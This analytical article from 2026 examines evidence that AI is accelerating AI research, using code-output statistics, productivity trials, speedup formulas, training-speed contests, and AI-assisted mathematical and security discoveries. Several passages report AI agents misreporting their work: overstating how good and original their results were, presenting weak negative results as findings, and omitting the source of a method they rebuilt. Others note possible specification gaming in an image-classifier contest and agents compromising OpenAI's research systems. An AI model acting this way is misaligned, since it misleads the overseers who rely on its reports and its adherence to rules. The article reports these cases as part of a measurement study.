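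In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Another passage in the article gives the comparison period as 2021–2025. If the average does include 2025, the increase since 2024 was more than eightfold, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise. Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the merged code by May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

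Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so review has become a bottleneck, and staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Claude's judgement improved less clearly than its output. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models to propose the next step without seeing what happened later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's proposal 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude was useful for catching mistakes but fell well short of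 researchers at their best, which agrees with the tests of research taste.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis of public code by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI judges estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totalled more than 24 hours on 8 per cent of the contributors' days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Nobody could have done that much by hand in a day, so if the estimates were roughly right, AI helped a lot on those days. How much it helped on the other 92 per cent of days is harder to judge.

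### From lines of code to a research speedup

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated what eight times the code would imply for the researcher uplift. His model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This uplift is equivalent to all of a company's researchers working 2.83 times as fast without AI.

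This version assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work is 1. (This σ is about tasks within one person's job and is separate from the σ between staff and computing power.) Kwa tried other values and found that the uplift hardly changed:

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed has risen | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
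| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

If the two kinds of work are poor substitutes, researchers who code faster need more of everything else and move their time to it, so code can rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster. If they are good substitutes, researchers put nearly all their time into code, and a smaller gain in speed is enough for the same rise. The two effects almost cancel, partly because eightfold happens to be near the 7.4-fold rise at which they cancel most closely. A σ of zero is impossible here, since code could then at most double.

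The uplift depends far more on β. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, eight times the code would give an uplift of 2, and at 70 per cent it would give 4.3. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time. Anthropic's figure also covers everyone who contributes code, some of whom may not work on research.

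To get from uplift to speedup, Kwa used a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's:

research speedup = uplift^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt stresses that he is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would make the speedup 1.4 or 2.1. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between staff and computing power, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

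The formula in the Redwood article covers only progress in algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, which don't grow when researchers work faster. Overall AI progress would then speed up by a factor of ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5. Kwa skips this step and compares 1.77 directly with Anthropic's warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of overall progress. With the step included, a doubling would require an uplift of about 5.3, rather than the 3.5 in Kwa's version.

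### Doubts about the code figures

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa calls the estimate sketchy, and thinks wordiness can't explain most of the increase. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times the next quarter and eight times the quarter after.

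Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Researchers now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were worth having, but nobody at Anthropic had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of work therefore overstates the gain.

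Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. But writing code is often more fun with AI, so they may be doing too much of it.

Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, gave these doubts more weight. He suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the argument for a large uplift "falls apart". But Kwa left out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

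Greenblatt's exponents and his two-thirds share for algorithms turn the competing estimates into speedups:

| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Speedup in algorithms | Speedup in all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, at face value | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| The same, if the code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| The same, with Rush's discounts | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
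| Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Median answer in Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

Greenblatt's row agrees with the overall speedup of 1.15 to 1.2 he gave slightly earlier in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). No row reaches a doubling of overall progress, so all of them are compatible with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported in April that the speedup was "well short of" a sustained doubling and came mostly from engineering, not research judgement.

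Anthropic also estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or 40 if the observed uplift was 4. Greenblatt finds this hard to believe. Under his formula, a doubling would require an uplift of 40 only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25, which is lower than the lowest value he considers plausible. To hold its estimate, Anthropic would have to believe that computing power limits research much more than Greenblatt thinks, or that its own poll is a poor measure of uplift.

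### Developers who felt faster and were slower

There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was 4 times as much, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

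METR's trial in early 2025 showed that developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The tools improved quickly after that, so METR ran a second trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both margins of error include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part,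 though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for three of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 15 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps two of those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving drops to about 6 per cent. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on other things while they waited, which made it hard to record how many hours a task took.

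Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. The workers said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They also recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, when the trial was finding a loss. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains. METR found public work by two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers and was confident that both had overstated the value they added.

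Estimates from records of agent use have the same weakness as the surveys. An analysis of 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times (METR, 2026). An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, including tasks that nobody would have done without it. Greenblatt thinks people asked that sort of question might reasonably answer anything from 3 to 20, even when the true uplift for engineering is 1.6.

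The trials are stronger evidence than staff estimates of uplift, and they justify cutting those estimates heavily. But they involved open-source developers with less capable tools than the AI companies used in mid-2026, so they give little reason to believe that uplift at Anthropic is now zero.

### When OpenAI restricted Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The company had to move computing power between models at short notice, which created a small unplanned experiment. Over the next week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models' use rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline.

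These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. By Yudkowsky's rough test of whether a field's facilities are ever idle, computing power was scarcer than ideas.

The episode is weaker evidence about discovery. OpenAI counted the machines in use, not what researchers learned from them, and a company that has already paid for machines will run fairly unpromising experiments before it leaves them idle. If the displaced Astra experiments would have taught researchers things that smaller models can't, the restriction could have set research back even though the total barely changed. Also, most of the Astra work in the preceding weeks had tested new safety and security measures, after agents compromised OpenAI's research systems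 in July. Finally, only the machines moved to other work, while the researchers and their agents stayed the same, so the figures show how easily one use of computing power replaces another, not how easily thinking replaces computing power.

### Whether capabilities are growing faster

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster, and on most measures they are. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

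Much of that acceleration has little to do with agents. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, when coding agents were still doing very little at the AI companies. A single good human idea can therefore speed up capability growth. METR (2026) adds that capability growth is a late signal because it can be seen only once a model exists, and that crediting it to AI requires estimating how much human researchers and extra computing power contributed.

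The main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Reasoning models probably don't fully explain the faster growth, because the first ones came out more than a year before October 2025. METR had also ruled out faster growth in training compute.

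*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The gain over having no AI would be larger, because Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help before October 2025.

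An overall speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 3.8 in Greenblatt's formula. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5. An uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considers possible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from the company's overall gain.

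The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the year. In April it described the speedup as "well short of" a doubling. In its August risk report, it said AI assistance had made research significantly faster, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, in which Anthropic called a speedup of more than 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in that version. Its *Review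 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Two of Anthropic's later system cards gave lower figures, at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, as thezvi notes. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders who see only the released models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

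Outsiders also can't check what caused the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended withholding details of what drives the speedup, partly because they would help other companies go faster.

METR's estimate and Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mainly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks automatically by rewarding correct answers. Scores on them may therefore rise faster than research ability, since it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good.

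## Training-speed contests: what AI agents find and where they stop

In public contests to train small AI models quickly, people and AI agents can work on the same research problem, and anyone can check the results. In the best-known contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants rewrite a training program to make a language model learn as fast as possible. The starting point is the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million adjustable numbers. Every entrant uses eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model's loss (its prediction error) on text it was not trained on falls to 3.28.

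METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors in the NanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, entrants had reached three minutes by January 2025 but stayed near that time until July, having already applied a long list of techniques.

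### Where the 31-fold speedup came from

The most important invention was Muon, an optimiser introduced in October 2024. An optimiser is the part of a training program that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Muon cut the record by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

Inventions like this account for a fairly small part of the total. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques that entrants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques they adapted 3.0 times, and ideas they invented 1.6 times, which multiply to a total speedup of roughly 31 times. When the records are sorted by depth instead, shallow and moderate ideas account for 21 of the 31-fold speedup.

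This makes shallow work look more productive than it is. Installing a new version of a software library takes little insight, but somebody else had to write the library. The early entrants were mostly catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records.

### What AI agents have added

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce records that people had already set. In each of its 19 tasks, agents started with the program behind one record and tried to reproduce the next, and they struggled even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

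The AI contributions look tiny next to the best human ones. The table uses figures from Cunningham and Shetty, except for the last row.

| Change | Found by | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two known techniques, ReLU² and QK-norm | People | 32% |
| Newly released FlexAttention software | People | 30% |
| Muon optimiser | People | 21% |
| Skip connections, from computer vision | People | 8% |
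| Faster library calls in place of Python loops | AI system (Hiverge) | 1.2% |
| Two chip operations merged into one | AI system (Locus) | 0.9% |
| Recursive's record, later in 2026 | AI system | 2.8% |

But the large human gains came early, when there was more to find. The 57 records after January 2025 cut the time from three minutes to 1.43, about 1.3 per cent each, and the AI records are ordinary by that standard. METR also found the AI records similar to recent human ones, but considered four too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas than people.

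The credits are an imperfect guide to how much AI contributed. Nobody disclosed how much computing power the AI systems used, how often they failed or how closely people directed them, while entrants who used an AI coding assistant without mentioning it are counted as human. By August, METR had found five AI contributions but could not tell whether the contest had sped up, and it saw no clear acceleration in other public optimisation problems. The newest record in the table comes from the AI Engineer (2026) conference, where the developer Recursive reported that its AI system had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, after 83 human records.

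Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a more automatic approach in March 2026 with his autoresearch project. An agent edits the training program for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. Over about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, or 3 per cent. Together these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *Autoresearch* (2026). The average gain was about 0.6 per cent per kept change.

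Karpathy had tuned the program by hand and missed all of these improvements. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and he called them real but not yet ground-breaking research. Recursive's system later made the same kind of program reach its previous best loss 1.3 times as fast. Part of its solution, storing information about pairs and triples of neighbouring words, resembles an idea that a person had already introduced in the speedrun.

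### Ten thousand runs on one optimiser

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, shows more clearly how agents depend on human ideas. The company set two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to work on one track of the contest. Entrants on this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. In two weeks the agents made about 10,000 training runs, and Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

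In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the other sessions, the agents could read what human entrants had published, and they made progress by combining and tuning those methods. Human entrants overtook the agents at one point, but the agents regained the lead with the help of Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human entrant had just released.

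The agents may also have dropped methods that would have worked, because they often tested a new optimiser without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change). They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. A thorough round of removing and retuning components saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over people.

Later in 2026 the company repeated the exercise with 18 models and 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042. The leaderboard's percentages imply a scale from about 3,290 steps down to 2,600. On that scale, Fable 5 covered 41 per cent of the distance in its first day and took nearly eight more days to cover another 41 per cent. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous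 AI Research* reports that almost every model found the same successful ideas, and that the best runs differed in following up weak signals for long enough to confirm them.

### The apple-picking model

These results resemble the orchard in which robots easily pick the low apples and cannot reach the high ones. Cunningham and Shetty turned the comparison into an equation. Apples are ideas for improving an algorithm. People can reach all of them, and an agent can reach only a share h:

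ideas remaining = h·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds ideas within reach. The first term covers the low ideas, which both can find, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find. Each unit of spending finds a fixed proportion of the ideas still within reach, so later ideas cost more than earlier ones.

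Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the ideas (h = 0.4) and find them 50 times as fast as people for the same money (r_H = 1, r_A = 50). At the start, a little money spent on agents finds 0.4 × 50 = 20 times as many ideas as the same money spent on people. The advantage shrinks as the low ideas run out, and it is gone once spending on agents reaches

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[h·(r_A − r_H) / ((1−h)·r_H)] = (1/50) · ln(0.4 × 49 / 0.6) = 0.07

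By then the agents have cleared 39 per cent of all ideas, which is nearly all they can reach. People alone would have had to spend 0.49 units to clear the same share, seven times as much money. What people have already spent cancels out of the formula, so this threshold is the same for a neglected algorithm and a well-studied one.

A second round of spending on agents is a poor investment. Another 0.07 units would clear 1.2 per cent of the original ideas, while the same money spent on people would clear 4.1 per cent. An agent that could reach half the tree instead of 40 per cent would clear a further 10 per cent for less than 0.05 units. Past the threshold, the returns to spending more on agents are close to zero, but the returns to better agents can still be high. The standard knowledge production function cannot represent this because it describes the state of a technology with a single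 number, A. If agents have already worked on one algorithm and only people have worked on another, the two can be equally efficient and still offer agents very different opportunities.

*ResearchGym* (2026) provides some evidence for the shape of these curves. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to improve on the baseline methods in published AI papers without seeing the papers' own solutions. It succeeded in one run out of 15, and its performance levelled off after about nine of the 24 available hours.

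A contest to train an image classifier on a single chip shows that AI agents can struggle to improve a program that another AI system has already optimised. That system, from the company Hiverge, had cut the record by about 23 per cent, from 2.59 seconds to 1.98. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then failed to improve on Hiverge's program. The stronger Claude Fable 5 produced a time of 1.828 seconds, though METR notes that the contest has not acknowledged this result and that it may partly exploit loopholes in the rules.

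### One jump or a lasting acceleration

After the agents have done their part, people find ideas at the same proportional rate as before. If a field spends one unit a year, the agents in the example save it 0.49 units of human work and cost 0.07. This puts the field about five months ahead, and the lead is the same ten years later.

Most models of AI-assisted research instead predict gains that keep growing. In Kwa's model of Anthropic's researchers, AI multiplies what each person gets done. In Forethought's model, AI replaces the researchers, and better software makes it possible to run more copies of the AI. If AI made everyone in the field 1.5 times as productive, the field would be six months ahead after one year and five years ahead after ten.

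For now, the two kinds of model are hard to tell apart. Companies release new AI models every few months, and each can reach slightly higher, so a series of jumps looks like a smooth, faster trend. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is consistent with both. It would be easier to tell them apart if AI models stopped improving, because in the apple-picking model the pace would soon fall back to what people could manage alone.

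Agents that work on AI itself can also raise the reach of their successors. In Cunningham and Shetty's extended version, each generation's reach depends on how many ideas people and agents have picked so far. Suppose that raising the reach by 10 points uncovers enough ideas to raise the next generation's by 8. The gains then shrink to 6.4 points, 5.1 and so on, and add up to 50. If the second gain is 12 points instead, the third is 14.4, and the gains keep growing without human help. The outcome depends on how many ideas lie just above the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy ones in pretraining, where it is expensive to learn whether a change works at scale, and more in the prompts and tools around a finished model.

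Nobody has measured that density. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' September estimates of 9 and 15 per cent imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. These estimates are too far apart to rely on either.

### What the model leaves out

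The equation treats people and agents as separate pickers, but researchers also use AI to do their own work faster. In a pilot trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. In the equation, this help raises r_H, so it would permanently accelerate progress. But the pilot used one short task with a measurable score, the kind of work agents already do well alone, and it did not compare either model with using no AI.

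The model also assumes a fixed stock of ideas, but a human discovery can create new ones that are easy to find, as Muon did. Prime Intellect's agents spent much of their time on variants of Muon, which they could not have found before somebody invented Muon itself. If this happens often, agents speed up progress after every human breakthrough for as long as the breakthroughs continue.

The third omission is the cost of experiments, which matters most for the leading companies. Prime Intellect's runs used only about 1.4 chip-hours each, so the agents could run 10,000 of them. When experiments are expensive, the agents' price advantage shrinks, because computing power costs the same whether a person or an agent uses it. If agents in the worked example were only five times as fast as people for the same money, it would be worth using them until they had cleared 25 per cent of the ideas, and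 the saving would drop from 0.42 units of human work to 0.09. Gains found in such small models may also fail to carry over to large ones, although Muon's did.

### Can agents invent a training method?

Most contests require a good score but no explanation, so an agent can set a record through a long search. Epoch AI designed a harder test, in which agents had to develop a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

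Neither model came close to the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of it, apparently by copying older methods the model knew. On a generous reading it achieved 35 per cent, but its method also made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and in their write-ups they overstated how good and original their results were. A company using such agents would need people to check every claim, which would offset some of the labour saved.

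The agents lacked more than ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had evidently learned about the human method in training but still did not match it. Fable 5 did not match it either, even with the paper's full text. Astra got the highest score of any agent by rebuilding part of the method, without mentioning where it came from.

One weakness of the comparison is that the human method is a published success. Nobody knows how many research teams with 3,000 chip-hours would have found anything as good, and most human research projects would probably also fall short of the best recent paper on their subject. The result shows that agents can't reliably produce such a method on demand, but not how far they are below a typical researcher.

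Agents have done much better on some similar problems. Anthropic asked nine of them how to train a strong model well using only a weaker model's judgements, a question from alignment research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours) for about $18,000. However, the comparison was uneven because the researchers were setting a baseline with existing methods, while the agents were free to look for new ones.

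*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that searched by trial and error for better ways to train language models. The best method they found raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. So agents can sometimes find new methods when each attempt gets a quick score. Epoch AI's task also had scores, which suggests that a measurable goal helps but is not enough.

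### Open-ended research

Many research questions have no score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

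The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first proposals closely resembled the original authors' own, and the reviewers found them impressive, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But the agents tested these proposals on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, got negative results and gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They then presented the weak negative results as findings.

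The agents also had warnings from AI reviewers, which never recommended accepting the papers across dozens of drafts and raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents had six days for work that took the human researchers months. But more time or money would probably not have changed the verdict, since both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

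## Software flaws, mathematics and algorithms: discovery in 2026

If AI agents are speeding up research, the effect should eventually appear in public records of discovery, as well as in contests and companies' own figures. In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush compared 22 such records for METR. They plotted each one over time and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might first become visible.

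A change of slope can reflect unreported help from AI, which a count of discoveries credited to AI would miss. But it can also reflect other changes in 2026, whose effects would then be wrongly credited to AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush, who audited the results, expect that some mistakes remain.

### Security flaws in software

The clearest acceleration was in reports of security flaws:

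| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data between computers | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

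The yearly pace assumes that reports keep arriving at the same rate for the rest of 2026. Hardly any of the Microsoft reports credit AI, so AI's share of the rise there is uncertain. Finders may have used AI without mentioning it, or companies may have searched harder by every means because they feared AI-assisted attackers.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number reported. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 45 per cent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more exploited flaws. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the gap may close. The additional flaws may also be less serious. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had a low severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But cURL also had 14 flaws rated above low in less than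 six months, compared with two in all of 2025.

### Open problems and algorithms

Mathematical discoveries are harder to count. METR counted solutions to open problems that mathematicians had listed in advance, so that easy new questions could not inflate the totals. AI helped solve three problems across five such lists between January and early August 2026. This is weak evidence that AI has sped up discovery. On one of the lists, by Ben Green, mathematicians solved 13 problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Since Green revised the list in December 2025, AI has settled one problem and half of another, and people have solved a third problem. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about one in nine.

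The much longer list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise, but METR had to use the publication year of the cited paper to guess when each problem was solved. The site's owner warns against using the list this way. Solutions also sped up in 2024, which METR has no good explanation for.

The seven records of progress in algorithms showed no clear change. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and has kept that pace. Only one of its changes is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Gurobi, commercial planning and scheduling software, became 0.6 per cent faster in its 2025 release, compared with 8.6 to 13.1 per cent in each of the previous three releases. AI's contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun were small.

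When discoveries are rare, several months without a new record is weak evidence that progress hasn't sped up. One of METR's seven records was the matrix-multiplication exponent, which people had improved only six times since 2010. Even if that rate had tripled in January 2026, there would have been almost a 50% chance of seeing no improvement by early August, two months before the record was next broken.

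### The matrix-multiplication exponent

The matrix multiplication exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two very large square grids of numbers grows with their side length. With the school method, doubling the side length multiplies the work by eight, so the exponent is 3. By 2024 the best proven exponent was 2.371339, so doubling the side length multiplies the work by 5.2. The six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by only 0.0024 in total.

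On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal AI model that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This lowered the bound by about fifty times as much as the previous six improvements combined. The proof showed that methods this fast exist but did not construct one. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), outside researchers soon constructed one that uses only integer arithmetic. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues showed in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) that the bound holds in every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

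On 24 November, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which would put the exponent at exactly 9/4. The argument starts from a different task, checking lists for repeated entries. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, a lower exponent would make it possible to compress many of the networks that do this task into a single, impossibly small network, so the exponent cannot be lower. The paper's result also covers methods that use division, but the computer-checked version covers only methods that never divide, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

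These results do not make computers faster. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's October proof gives no matrix size at which the new approach would be competitive. METR listed the exponent with the algorithms, but it is a mathematical problem, and its fall does not explain why chess programs and planning software have not sped up.

### How much people guided the AI

AI also settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics between May and November. People had very different roles in these results:

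| Result | Public date (2026) | What people did | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | 20 May | Set the problem while testing a model, then simplified the proof | Nine mathematicians studied it |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | July | A mathematician worked with Claude Fable 5 | Direct calculation is enough |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s | By computer, and a committee of five physicists |
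| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | A mathematician chose the line of attack | By computer |

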